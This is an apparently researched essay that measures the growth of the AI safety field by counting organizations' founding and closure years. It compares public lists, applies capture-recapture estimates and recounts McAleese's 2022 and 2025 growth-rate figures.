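# Founding and closure dates of AI safety organizations as a measure of the field's growth

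## What a count of organizations can show about a field's growth

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Its first dedicated organization opened in 2000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has more than 110 entries across two lists, one for technical research and one for governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Measuring how fast the field grew in between requires only each organization's name, the year it began and, if it has ended, the year it closed. Counting the organizations active in each year then gives a growth curve. The counting is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which organizations to include and which dates to give them.

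The organizations vary in type. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the first founding to July 27, 2000, when Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University, followed in 2005. More university centers opened in the 2010s, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, as did policy groups such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Some entries are AI companies that also do safety research, such as Anthropic, which began in 2021. Others are startups that sell safety tools, single professors' research groups, or one person working alone. Governments were the last to join, with Britain and the United States both launching AI safety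 institutes in 2023.

Organizations are much easier to count than people. Most have a name, a website and some kind of launch announcement, and a nonprofit founded in 2005 can be counted the same way as one founded in 2025. Estimates of the number of people are less certain. One estimate in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* put technical AI safety at 110 to 552 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers make one), at 90 percent confidence. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives only a rough estimate of safety staff inside the AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its staff figures on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the last step an "intuitive guess".

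In the spring of 2026, a contractor for MATS Research, an organization that trains AI safety researchers, spent several weeks trying to find every organization in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor's *ai safety ecosystem research notes* mention a funder who appeared in senior positions at four organizations, while the contractor was on no organization's staff list. The notes list the China AI Safety and Development Association, a Chinese network of AI safety institutions, as having no staff. The 2025 analysis gives it ten, but both sources treat it as one organization.

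Organizations are easier to count in past years than their staff. An organization counts as one in every year it exists, so its founding year is enough to place it in 2010 or 2015, but its staff in those years is usually unknown. The 2025 analysis assigned each organization its 2025 staff from its first year onward, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The technical list rises from 56 full-time equivalents in 2015 to 108 in 2016 because five entries were founded in 2016 and each is counted at its 2025 staff. A reader who remembered 2015 guessed that there were at most 30 people that year, and the author agreed that the estimate was too high.

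### Stock, foundings and closures

Four terms recur in any count of this kind. The stock is the number of organizations active at a given moment. The founding flow is the number of organizations founded in a given period, normally a calendar year. A cohort is all the organizations founded in the same year. The closure rate is the share of active organizations that close in a year, which survival statistics calls the hazard rate. One identity ties the stock to the flows:

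stock this year = stock last year + foundings − closures

The table covers a made-up field of ten organizations, A to J, founded over five years. It shows how many were open at the end of each year, and each year's closures as a share of the number open at the end of the previous year.

| Year | Founded | Closed | Stock at year's end | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | none | 2 | – |
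| 2 | C | none | 3 | 0% |
| 3 | D, E, F | B | 5 | 33% |
| 4 | G, H | D | 6 | 20% |
| 5 | I, J | E | 7 | 17% |

Year 5 starts with six organizations, gains two and loses one, for a total of 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. Of the three organizations founded in year 3, only F still exists two years later. The founding flow peaks in year 3 and then drops, but the stock keeps rising to the end. People often miss that the stock rises whenever foundings outnumber closures, even if the founding flow is flat or falling.

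Dividing the identity by last year's stock shows that the growth rate equals the founding rate (foundings per existing organization) minus the closure rate. In year 4 that is 40 percent minus 20 percent, or 20 percent. The same growth rate can therefore result from different amounts of turnover. The 2025 analysis fitted a growth rate of 24 percent a year to technical organizations, which could result from a founding rate of 24 percent with no closures, or a founding rate of 39 percent with a closure rate of 15 percent.

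### Census and reconstruction

A researcher can fill in the stock column in two ways. In a repeated census, the researcher makes a new list every year, so each organization is recorded while it is operating and stays on the earlier lists if it later closes. In a retrospective reconstruction, the researcher makes one list today and uses the founding dates to count the organizations in earlier years. If a list made at the end of year 5 includes only the seven survivors, the reconstruction shows one organization in year 1 instead of two. This error is called survivorship bias.

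A census count can rise from one year to the next because the compiler searched harder or defined the field more broadly, even if the field hasn't changed. A reconstruction from founding and closure dates at least applies one search and one definition to all years. Census totals also show only the net change. An increase from five organizations to six could mean one founding, or two foundings and a closure, and the only way to tell is to match the names across the two lists.

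The published growth curves for AI safety were reconstructed after the fact. For the 2025 analysis, the author compiled the two lists, noted founding years, counted the organizations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals. The same author had made an earlier list in 2022, but the 2025 version also revised the figures for earlier years, so the two lists are not successive rounds of one census. One reader noticed that the estimated number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from below 50 in the older version to above 100 in the newer one. The author attributed this to the added organizations and the cruder rule for estimating past staff.

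The MATS mapping of spring 2026 was a true census, but it was done only once, so it shows only how many AI safety organizations existed at that time. Repeating it with the same rules would give a growth rate.

### Organizational ecology

Sociologists have counted organizations this way for half a century in a field called organizational ecology, which studies foundings and closures across whole populations of organizations. *Why Do Some Companies Thrive While Others Fail?* (George 2002) traces the field to a 1977 paper by Michael Hannan and John Freeman. Hannan was uneasy that research on organizations dealt mostly with large, dominant firms, when an industry might contain hundreds that nobody noticed. The remedy was to record every organization that had entered or left a population since its beginning. The sources can be unusual; a study of small breweries drew on collectors of beer mats.

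The most important rule for counting AI safety organizations is to include the small and failed ones. Hannan, in the encyclopedia entry *Organizations, Demography of*, calls it crucial to gather life histories of insignificant organizations along with famous ones, since a selective list yields selective findings. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, reports that the American car industry had 2,149 producers between 1885 and 1981, plus more than 3,000 organized attempts that never produced a car. A list of producers alone would therefore cover at most 42 percent of everyone who tried.

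Carroll shows that leaving out the smallest firms can exclude important ones, because list-makers can tell which small firms mattered only in hindsight. A threshold of ten cars a year, for example, would have excluded Buick, Olds and Packard, all of which had tiny early operations.

The same experiment works on the AI safety data. The technical table in the 2025 analysis has 69 rows, and excluding organizations with fewer than five full-time equivalents would remove 26 of them, mostly the newest. The 2024 cohort, the largest in the table, would shrink from 15 to 4, making it look as if foundings had collapsed.

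It is less settled whether the rule should cover attempts that never became operating organizations. The MATS contractor found many websites that someone had evidently started quickly and then abandoned. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, note that researchers usually do not count such attempts as foundings until there is an operating entity or a formal incorporation. The car study kept the attempts and counted them separately from the producers. That seems the better practice where the records allow it, because later users can combine the two groups but cannot recover attempts that were never recorded.

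The closest model for a count of AI safety organizations may be Hannan and Freeman's (1987) study of trade unions, *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*. They tried to find every national union that had existed in the United States, "however briefly", from 1836 to 1985. They started from ten listings published between 1887 and 1985, then added unions found in annual reports and labor histories. This was a reconstruction, but it drew on old lists, so a union that had died by 1900 still had a fair chance of appearing. They obtained usable histories of 633 unions. Only 479 of these began when a group of workers formed a new national union; the rest came out of mergers, splits and similar events. For more than half of the unions, they could find the year of founding but not the exact date.

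Populations counted in this way tend to grow slowly and erratically at first, then rise rapidly, level off and decline. Carroll describes this pattern in populations as different as newspapers, banks, wineries and day care centers. The usual explanation is that while organizations of a given kind are rare, each new one makes the kind more familiar to funders and recruits, which makes founding easier. Once they are common, competition for the same money and people makes founding harder.

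Hannan and Freeman put this into a formula. Their starting point was the Yule process, a standard model of births in which every existing organization gives rise to new ones at the same constant rate. With *N* for the stock and *c* for that constant,

founding rate = *cN*

If the closure rate is constant too, and lower than *c*, the stock grows exponentially on average. The union data did not fit, because foundings per existing union rose at first and then slowed. So Hannan and Freeman let the founding rate vary, other influences held fixed, in proportion to

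*N*^α · exp(β*N*²), with α > 0 and β < 0

The first factor makes foundings more frequent as the stock grows, but the second eventually outweighs it, so the founding rate peaks when the stock reaches *N* = √(−α/2β) and then falls. Fitting an exponential curve to the stock of AI safety organizations amounts to using the simpler model, which has no ceiling. The curve can describe the steep middle stretch of the common path quite well, but it doesn't show where that stretch ends.

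### Size, output and quality

The union study also shows how a count of organizations can mislead. The number of American unions levelled off about 40 years before union membership began its steepest rise. From the count alone, an observer would have concluded that the labor movement had stopped growing before it became a mass movement. Some unions never tried to be large. The International Association of Siderographers, whose members print banknotes and stock certificates, began in 1899 and was still active in 1985, but never had more than 300 members.

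AI safety organizations vary widely in size. In the technical table of the 2025 analysis, the five largest entries have a total of 181 full-time equivalents, 30 percent of all active staff, while the five smallest have one each. Yet both groups add five to the count of organizations. The count also does not change when a company's safety team doubles, which is a serious gap because some of the field's largest teams are inside AI companies.

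Output varies just as widely. Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees in spring 2026, according to the *ai safety ecosystem research notes*. Its public output consisted of a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. It counts as one organization, as does a group with as many employees that publishes every month. Founding dates also don't show whether published work is good, which readers have to judge.

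Finally, a count of organizations misses changes within them. Organizational ecology accepts this omission because its central tenet, as Singh and Lumsden describe it, is that organizations are subject to strong inertia and populations change mostly because new organizations replace old ones. That is a strong assumption for young research groups in a fast-moving field. For example, the Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, its mission later became reducing the risk of an unfriendly one, but a list of founding dates doesn't record that change.

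## The lists of AI safety organizations and what they leave out

No public register has a category for AI safety organizations, so anyone counting them starts from a list that someone else made for another reason. Four public lists are worth considering: the map on the website AISafety.com, a database called AI Watch, the *Timeline of AI safety* and a Stanford database of civil society groups. Their makers had different purposes, and this affected which organizations they included and whether they recorded any dates.

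### The AISafety.com map

The best-known list began as an illustrated map of the field, which a volunteer published in 2023. Nonlinear, a nonprofit, paid for the work through a bounty. *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, the post announcing the map, lists its contents as research organizations, blogs and forums, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career support and funders. The entries came from a public spreadsheet, where readers could comment with corrections. In April 2025 Bryce Robertson, who manages AISafety.com, announced a rebuilt version in *Map of AI Safety v2*. The new version has 16 categories and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects.

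*AISafety.com resources for AI safety* describes AISafety.com as a "list-of-lists" and an entry point for newcomers. Its makers had heard from many people who wanted to contribute to AI safety but had trouble finding courses, jobs and funders. The site runs on about $100,000 a year, which pays one full-time and one part-time salary, and about 30 volunteers do the rest of the work. Visitors can suggest new entries and corrections.

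One map of AI safety, made for newcomers, includes many entries that a census of organizations would leave out. On March 25, 2026, it had about 310 live entries. Of these, 47 were blogs, newsletters, podcasts or video channels, 40 were courses, fellowships and other training, and 33 were funders or guides to funding. The AI developers xAI and DeepSeek also have entries, although the *ai safety ecosystem research notes*, written by a contractor, report that they "basically don't have safety teams". Some entries are documents, such as a set of policy proposals called *Narrow Path*.

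Many organizations appear more than once. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group and funder, has one entry for itself, one for its fellowships and one for its podcast. AISafety.com has one entry for itself and five for its pages. Only 66 entries, about a fifth of the total, are labeled "conceptual research" or "empirical research", the map's two labels for safety research.

Robertson's *Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs* presents flashcards for 167 active organizations, projects and programs from an earlier version of the map. The rise from 167 to about 310 does not measure the field's growth, since some of it may come from more thorough searching.

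The cards on the map give a name, a short description and a category, but no founding date, so a researcher who uses the map to find organizations has to look up every date elsewhere. The map's graveyard keeps the names of projects that have ended instead of deleting them, but it is incomplete. The live part of the map still includes New York University's Alignment Research Group, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* marks as closed in 2024, and a blog whose card describes it as no longer active. An organization's absence from the graveyard is therefore weak evidence that it is still running.

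### AI Watch

AI Watch mainly records who works where. It covers people, organizations and products such as websites and tools. Issa Rice began developing it on October 23, 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik. Rice wrote that there were "no firm criteria for inclusion", but in practice looked for organizations that explicitly stated an interest in AI safety and preferably had some output. Funders were left for Naik's separate donations database, so AI Watch would mostly exclude the 33 funding entries on the AISafety.com map.

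The dates in AI Watch are the start and end dates of people's jobs. Contributors fill them in from LinkedIn, blog posts and old copies of team pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past websites. These dates could be very useful for counting organizations. The earliest start date among an organization's staff is a fair estimate of its operating date, the day it first had staff doing its work. This often differs from the date in a launch announcement. If every position at an organization has an end date, the organization has probably closed.

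Rice wrote that start and end dates were difficult to find and that many had not yet been entered. A blank end date can therefore mean that someone still works at an organization or that nobody checked. The database's instructions include a search for people who have two or more positions with no end date at the same organization, since this often means that someone forgot to enter one. The date fields also require a full year, month and day, so a contributor who knows only that a job began in February 2016 still has to pick a day.

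Naik's donations database handles this better. It has fields for an organization's launch date, the precision of that date, and the web page it came from. Any list of founding dates would benefit from the precision and source fields, because users could then tell a documented date from a guess.

Contributors still maintain AI Watch. Its code and data last changed on January 30, 2026, more than eight years after the project began, with 138 issues open. But a database maintained by a few people can have large gaps. In 2022 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that AI Watch seemed "very bad" and lacked entries for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Apart Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several well-known researchers.

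This mattered because others had relied on the database. A widely read introduction to effective altruism put the number of people working on AI safety at about 300, citing AI Watch among its sources. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours gave the same figure, apparently from AI Watch alone. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* later used the database to estimate the number organization by organization. This method gave a mean of 196 full-time equivalents in technical work and 151 in governance and strategy. According to the post, the result would be too low if organizations were missing, and too high if the database counted people twice or included some who had left.

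Part of the gap in 2022 was probably reporting delay, the time between an organization's founding and its appearance in a list. According to the 2025 analysis, ARC was founded in 2021 and Conjecture and Apart in 2022, so all three were new. Delay is a poor explanation for the absence of GovAI, which was founded in 2018 according to the same analysis.

### The Timeline of AI safety

Of the four lists, the *Timeline of AI safety* on Timelines Wiki is the closest to a list of founding dates. It is meant to include a row for the launch of every AI safety organization. When no exact date can be found, it gives an estimate based on the history of the organization's website or on public announcements, so the estimates are closer to when organizations were announced than to when they began operating. The precision also varies, from an exact day for the Singularity Institute to only a year for the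 Future of Humanity Institute.

The organizations are rows in a general history of the field, alongside books, conferences, large grants and films about dangerous machines. One advantage for counting is that the editors record events as they happen and have no reason to remove a launch after the organization fails. Their summary of 2022, for example, covers both the launch of the FTX Future Fund and its collapse later that year, when its parent company failed. The 2025 analysis leaves out the fund.

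A history has the disadvantage of favoring notable events. The timeline's summary of 2022 includes only one new organization, the Future Fund, while the technical table of the 2025 analysis has 14 entries founded in 2022. The full timeline has more rows than the summaries, but a researcher would still need to check how many small launches the editors noticed, especially in recent years, when there were many more small launches.

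### Stanford's AI Civil Society Database

Lucy Bernholz and Brenna Blake of Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab had noticed that civil society groups were discussing AI more and more. In *AI Civil Society Database*, they began with two hypotheses. The first was that there were hundreds of new organizations for "trustworthy" or "safe" AI, with a small group of closely connected people behind them. The second was that an unusually large share were hybrids, meaning organizations with several names and legal forms that shared founders, funders or employees.

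If the first hypothesis is right, a list of several hundred organizations would exaggerate the number of separate efforts. If the second is right, a single effort could appear several times, as a charity, a company and a project. Bernholz and Blake present the database as a way to investigate these hypotheses but give no results with it.

This list was compiled mostly between July and November 2023 from the websites of organizations and funders and from news articles. An organization qualified if it claimed to develop or research tools to make AI "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical". This definition is much broader than those used for the other lists, since work on "responsible" AI often concerns privacy or discrimination. One column gives the decision rules for websites in other languages, China and Russia, and groups connected to effective altruism.

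They also ask users to cite the date on which they downloaded the data, because the contents keep changing. Anyone using one of the other lists should do the same. Two researchers can get different numbers from the AISafety.com map because they looked at it a year apart, and readers can't tell that this is the reason unless both give the date of the copy they used.

### What an older directory got wrong

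Social scientists have had the same problem with a much larger list. Scholars use the Encyclopedia of Associations, a commercial directory, to study American interest groups, although its publisher did not design it for research. In *Understanding selection bias, time-lags and measurement bias in secondary data sources*, Bevan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2013) examined the directory's accuracy, its coverage and its delay in recording events. They found that it is biased toward large, established groups and runs about four years behind the events it records.

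A directory with a four-year lag would leave out most of the AI safety field, though the same lag is only a minor problem in a study of American associations over several decades. Of the 69 entries in the technical table of the 2025 analysis, 44 date from 2022 or later, so a directory running four years late would have listed only the other 25 in 2025.

Web lists are faster than that, since the 2025 table already had five organizations founded that year. But closures may take longer to appear than foundings, because a new organization wants publicity and may submit its own entry, while one that has run out of money has little reason to notify the list's maintainer.

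### Estimating what both lists miss

Comparing two lists can also help estimate how many organizations are missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch carry a mark, the first catch probably contained half the fish in the lake.

With organizations, being on the first list takes the place of the mark. Let *n*₁ be the number of organizations on the first list, *n*₂ the number on the second and *m* the number on both. If the second list contains the fraction *m*/*n*₁ of the organizations on the first, it should contain about the same fraction of all *N* organizations. So *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, which gives

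*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

This formula tends to give too high a number when the lists are short, and it fails completely when they have nothing in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a small correction in 1951:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

The technical table of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and the March 2026 version of the AISafety.com map can be used for a trial if both lists cover the same kind of organization. The table has 69 entries, three of which it marks as closed. The map puts another eight, including MATS and Britain's AI Security Institute, under training, support, funding, forecasting or governance without a research label. Excluding these 11 leaves 58.

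The map has 66 entries with one of the two research labels. Five are not separate groups: a wiki, a forum, a research strategy, a software platform and a professor whose group already has its own entry. The count here excludes those five, along with MIRI and the New York University group, because both are among the three closures in the table. That leaves 59 entries.

Two entries match if they refer to the same group, even under different names. "David Krueger (Cambridge)" in the table is the Krueger AI Safety Lab on the map, for example. A founder's blog or an organization's product is not enough for a match, which rules out Jacob Steinhardt's research group because only his blog is on the map. Under this rule, 38 groups are on both lists, and Chapman's formula gives

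*N* = (59 × 60) / 39 − 1 ≈ 90

The two lists together contain 79 different groups, so the estimate implies that about 11 more are on neither list. The standard error is about 5, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 80 to 100. This range accounts only for chance. Matching the groups differently changes the estimate little. It falls to 87 if Neuronpedia, the software platform on the map, counts as the same group as its maker, Decode Research, and the physicist Max Tegmark's foundation counts as the same group as his university group.

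The map lacks 20 of the table's 58 groups. Twelve of those are at universities, including Dawn Song's and Sharon Li's research groups, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and a student team at Harvard. Three of the other eight are startups that sell AI security: Lakera, Realm Labs and Virtue AI. Gray Swan is the only startup in the table's security category that the map includes.

| Kind of group | In the 2025 table | On the map | On both | Estimated total |
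|---|---|---|---|---|
| At universities | 17 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
| All others | 41 | 52 | 33 | 64 |
| All groups | 58 | 59 | 38 | 90 |

The map includes only 5 of the table's 17 university groups, but 33 of the other 41 organizations. Its makers probably knew the groups that took part in the AI safety community and had less contact with those that mostly publish at machine learning conferences or sell to businesses. They had no rule against groups run by professors, since the map includes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Algorithmic Alignment Group.

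Size doesn't explain the gaps. The median group has an estimated five full-time-equivalent staff both among the 38 groups that the map includes and among the 20 that it lacks, so a staff-size threshold would not make the two lists agree any better. Bevan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the Encyclopedia favored large groups.

The table lacks 21 of the 59 research groups on the map, including Safe Superintelligence and Cavendish Labs, a small research community in Vermont. Two of the 21, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the AI Objectives Institute, are in the non-technical table of the same analysis, so the author knew of them but classified them differently.

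### When lists are not independent

The estimate of 23 university groups is implausibly low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, commenting on the 2025 analysis, wrote that many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organization. The researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. Only one of the 79 groups on the two lists, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, is in China.

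Capture-recapture cannot correct for this, because it assumes that being on one list makes a group no more likely to be on the other. A well-known nonprofit in Berkeley or London will almost certainly be on both lists, while a group that publishes in Chinese and never appears on the forums where people compile these lists has almost no chance of being on either. The well-known groups raise the overlap *m*, which is in the denominator, so the estimate comes out too low.

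Copying has the same effect. Suppose the volunteers behind the map had added eight of the 38 shared groups only because they saw them in the spreadsheet. Their own search would then have found 51 groups, 30 of them also in the spreadsheet, and the formula would give 59 × 52 / 31 − 1, or about 98. Copying would therefore have lowered the estimate by about eight organizations. If one list were a complete copy of the other, the formula would give the length of the list, implying that no organizations were missing.

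Nobody has documented how much copying took place between these two lists, but copying is common in this field. The *Interactive AI Governance Map* builds on the earlier AI safety map and a funding spreadsheet. The 2025 analysis used data on organizations from Ryan Kidd of MATS and a search for more with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that reads web pages and could easily have come across the AISafety.com map. Readers also make the lists more alike by suggesting the same organizations to several of them. For example, readers suggested adding Apart Research to the *Database of orgs relevant to longtermist/x-risk work*, and it is also in the 2025 table and on the map.

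Other errors raise the estimate by reducing the overlap between the table and the map. The table was compiled by about September 2025, so a group founded that winter could appear only on the map. A group that changed its name could be missed as a match. A few of the 20 unmatched groups may also fall outside what the map counts as research. Harvard's student team, for example, might have been filed under training. Removing it lowers the estimate from 90 to 88, so these errors are probably smaller than the effect of shared visibility and copying. It seems best to treat 90 as a minimum for technical research groups under this definition.

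Even a very incomplete list can give a good growth rate if it misses about the same share of old and new organizations. The map's coverage is fairly even. Of the groups in the comparison, it includes 13 of the 21 founded by 2021 (62 percent) and 25 of the 37 founded since then (68 percent). If the table's coverage is similarly even, the missing groups affect the field's measured size much more than its measured growth rate. But the comparison covers only groups still active in 2025, so it cannot detect survivorship bias.

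## How two lists of founding years became growth rates

Stephen McAleese has twice calculated growth rates from a list of AI safety organizations. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) counted 20 technical organizations, estimated their growth at 14 percent a year and forecast 40 by 2029. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, counted 70 technical organizations, 67 of them active, and estimated their growth at 24 percent a year. It also counted 49 non-technical organizations, growing at about 30 percent a year.

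The underlying tables, which McAleese published, show that most of the increase from 14 to 24 percent between the two posts comes from a longer list and a later starting year. Without the tables, the posts would suggest that growth sped up sharply after 2022.

### From names to a curve

In 2022 McAleese listed groups working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and readers corrected the list in the comments. Two groups were removed from the non-technical list because they seemed to have no full-time researchers, and the company GoodAI was moved to the technical list. In 2025 McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research to find organizations, then visited their websites.

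Each organization then needed a founding year, even if it had no obvious beginning. The founding dates of 2022 for three professors' research groups were "rough guesses", but McAleese thought they made little difference to the result.

The third step was adding up the stock for each year. McAleese plotted these totals and fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that the stock grows by the same percentage every year. With *N* for the stock, *t* for the number of years since the start, *a* for the starting level and *g* for the growth rate, the curve is

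*N* = *a*(1 + *g*)^*t*

Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

ln *N* = ln *a* + *t* · ln(1 + *g*)

The usual way to estimate *g* is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly totals and take its slope. For the 2025 technical table, the slope from 2010 to 2025 is 0.217, and e^0.217 is 1.24, which matches the published 24 percent. Fitting an exponential curve to the totals themselves gives more weight to the large recent ones and raises the rate to 27 percent. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate by about three percentage points, apart from any problems with the data.

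### A recount of the technical table

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* originally listed Apart Research twice in its technical table. A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed the duplicate, and McAleese agreed to remove it, which leaves 69 rows instead of 70. The staff total in the text, 629, matches the 69 rows, but the number of organizations still seems to include the duplicate. Three of the 69 organizations have closed, so 66 are active.

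The 2022 post also gives inconsistent counts of organizations, with 20 in its text, 21 in its staff table, and only 18 in its table of founding years. One of the 18 is the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers from many organizations post.

The next table shows the 2025 list year by year. The stock in 2010 includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, both founded before that year. The last column gives the values of the exponential curve fitted to the logarithms.

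| Year | Founded | Closed | Stock | Growth | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 33% | 3 |
| 2012 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 5 |
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 25% | 6 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 7 |
| 2016 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 9 |
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10% | 11 |
| 2018 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 18% | 14 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0% | 17 |
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 23% | 21 |
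| 2021 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 56% | 26 |
| 2022 | 14 | 0 | 39 | 56% | 33 |
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 49 | 26% | 41 |
| 2024 | 15 | 3 | 61 | 24% | 51 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 0 | 66 | 8% | 63 |

Annual growth was within two percentage points of 24 percent in only four of the 15 years. Early on, a single founding could change the rate by 25 points or more, so the yearly figures before about 2016 mean little. Averages over longer periods are more informative. The stock grew by an average of 18 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, 56 percent in 2021 and 2022, and 25 percent in 2023 and 2024.

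The list shows that the pace of foundings increased in 2021. It has been fairly steady since then, with 48 foundings from 2021 to 2024, an average of 12 a year. Adding the same number of organizations each year produces a falling percentage growth rate, because the total keeps growing.

### Why the rate rose from 14 to 24 percent

The 2022 post started its curve for the number of researchers in 2000, and probably did the same for organizations. Fitting the 18 founding years from 2000 onward gives a growth rate of 13 percent, close to the published 14. The 2025 analysis starts in 2010, so it leaves out a decade in which the 2022 list grew from one organization to two.

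Fitting both lists by the same method, over different periods, separates the effects:

| List | Years fitted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2000–2022 | 13% |
| 2022 | 2010–2022 | 19% |
| 2025 | 2010–2022 | 22% |
| 2025 | 2010–2025 | 24% |

Of the 11-point increase, six points come from the later starting year, three from the revised list, and only two from adding the years after 2022. Revising the list before changing the starting year would shift one or two points between those two causes, but the years after 2022 would still contribute two.

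Comparing the two lists' totals directly is worse, because going from 20 organizations to 67 in three years would mean growth of 50 percent a year. Within the 2025 list, the stock rose from 39 to 66 over the same period, or 19 percent a year.

The staff estimates are another reason not to read the two published growth rates for organizations as a trend. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the growth in technical researchers at 28 percent a year, and the 2025 analysis put the growth in technical staff at 21 percent. Reading these rates the same way would suggest that staff growth slowed while the growth of organizations sped up, but McAleese had changed the method for staff too. In the 2022 model, each organization's staff rose gradually from zero. The cruder 2025 rule raises the early totals, which lowers the growth rate.

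The forecast of 40 organizations by 2029 was much too low. At 14 percent growth a year, it implies about 24 organizations in 2025. Organizations missing from the 2022 count explain only part of the error. Even starting from the 20 that McAleese counted that year, adding the later foundings in the 2025 table and subtracting its three closures gives about 46, which already exceeds the 2029 forecast. The staff forecast was closer, as the old model predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025 and the new estimate is 604.

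### Organizations that the 2022 list lacked

The two lists also give different stocks of organizations for the same past years, although these should match. This table compares them. For the 2022 list, it uses the 18 rows that have founding years.

| Year | 2022 list | 2025 list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 8 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 9 | 16 | 1.8 |
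| 2021 | 12 | 25 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 18 | 39 | 2.2 |

The revisions are largest for the most recent years, so the 2022 list understated how fast the field was growing when McAleese made it. The 2025 list may do the same.

Matching names between the two lists helps explain the revisions. Of the 39 organizations that the 2025 table dates to 2022 or earlier, 19 were among the 21 groups named in 2022. This count matches "Vincent Conitzer" in the new table to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab in the old one, since Conitzer directs that lab. McAleese may have added each of the other 20 after adopting a wider definition, after learning of an existing organization late, or because the organization began after the first post came out on September 28, 2022.

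| Reason | Dated 2021 or earlier | Dated 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Late discovery | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Late discovery or later founding | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All additions | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The eight additions under wider scope are of kinds that the first technical list left out or put elsewhere. In 2022 McAleese counted independent researchers and the participants in MATS's training program under "Other". In 2025 MATS has its own entry, and so do the researchers Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, each with a staff of one. Epoch AI, a forecasting group, was on the non-technical list in 2022 and is on both lists in 2025. The other four are Constellation, a shared research center; Lakera, a security startup; Harvard's student team; and PIBBSS, which trains researchers, like MATS.

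Another eight existed before 2022 and resemble organizations that McAleese had included, so they were most likely discovered late. Five are at universities: the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the groups of Scott Niekum, Sharon Li, Dawn Song and He He. The first list included some professors' groups, such as Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's, but missed these. The other three are Truthful AI, CORAL and EleutherAI.

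That leaves four organizations dated 2022: Dovetail Research and the groups of Max Tegmark, David Bau and Yaodong Yang. The year alone does not show whether they began before or after the end of September. Even if all four began later, they would account for only a fifth of the additions.

This sorting involves some judgment. Someone could argue that Lakera was a late discovery, or that Song's work on adversarial attacks was outside the 2022 definition. But the 13 additions dated 2021 or earlier cannot be later foundings unless the dates are wrong.

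Some dates are wrong. The 2025 table dates ACS, a research group in Prague, to 2023, but the 2022 list already included it, with two researchers. Between the two lists, DeepMind's founding year changed from 2012 to 2010, and that of Sam Bowman's group at New York University changed from 2020 to 2022. Encultured AI is on the 2022 list but missing from the 2025 table, with no closure recorded.

The non-technical list changed in the same way. In 2022 it named 12 organizations, all of which are in the 2025 table. That table has 25 organizations dated 2022 or earlier, so the estimated number for 2022 again doubled. Most of the additions were already several years old in 2022, including the AI Now Institute, dated 2017, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, dated 2018.

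The reader who questioned the higher staff figure for 2016 added that McAleese always revised past years upward. The reader suggested that each new list adds people who had already been working in the field for years, and that the 2025 estimate was probably 50 to 100 percent too low for the same reason. McAleese instead explained the upward revisions by the longer list and the new staffing rule.

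For organizations, both are partly right. The 20 additions equal 95 percent of the 21 groups named in 2022, but eight of them were added because the scope widened, which may not happen again. The other 12 equal 57 percent of the 2022 count, or 38 percent if the four uncertain cases were founded later. If the 2025 list is equally incomplete, there were between 91 and 104 active technical organizations instead of 66. A shortfall of this size is quite plausible, since the comparison with the AISafety.com map suggested at least 90 research groups.

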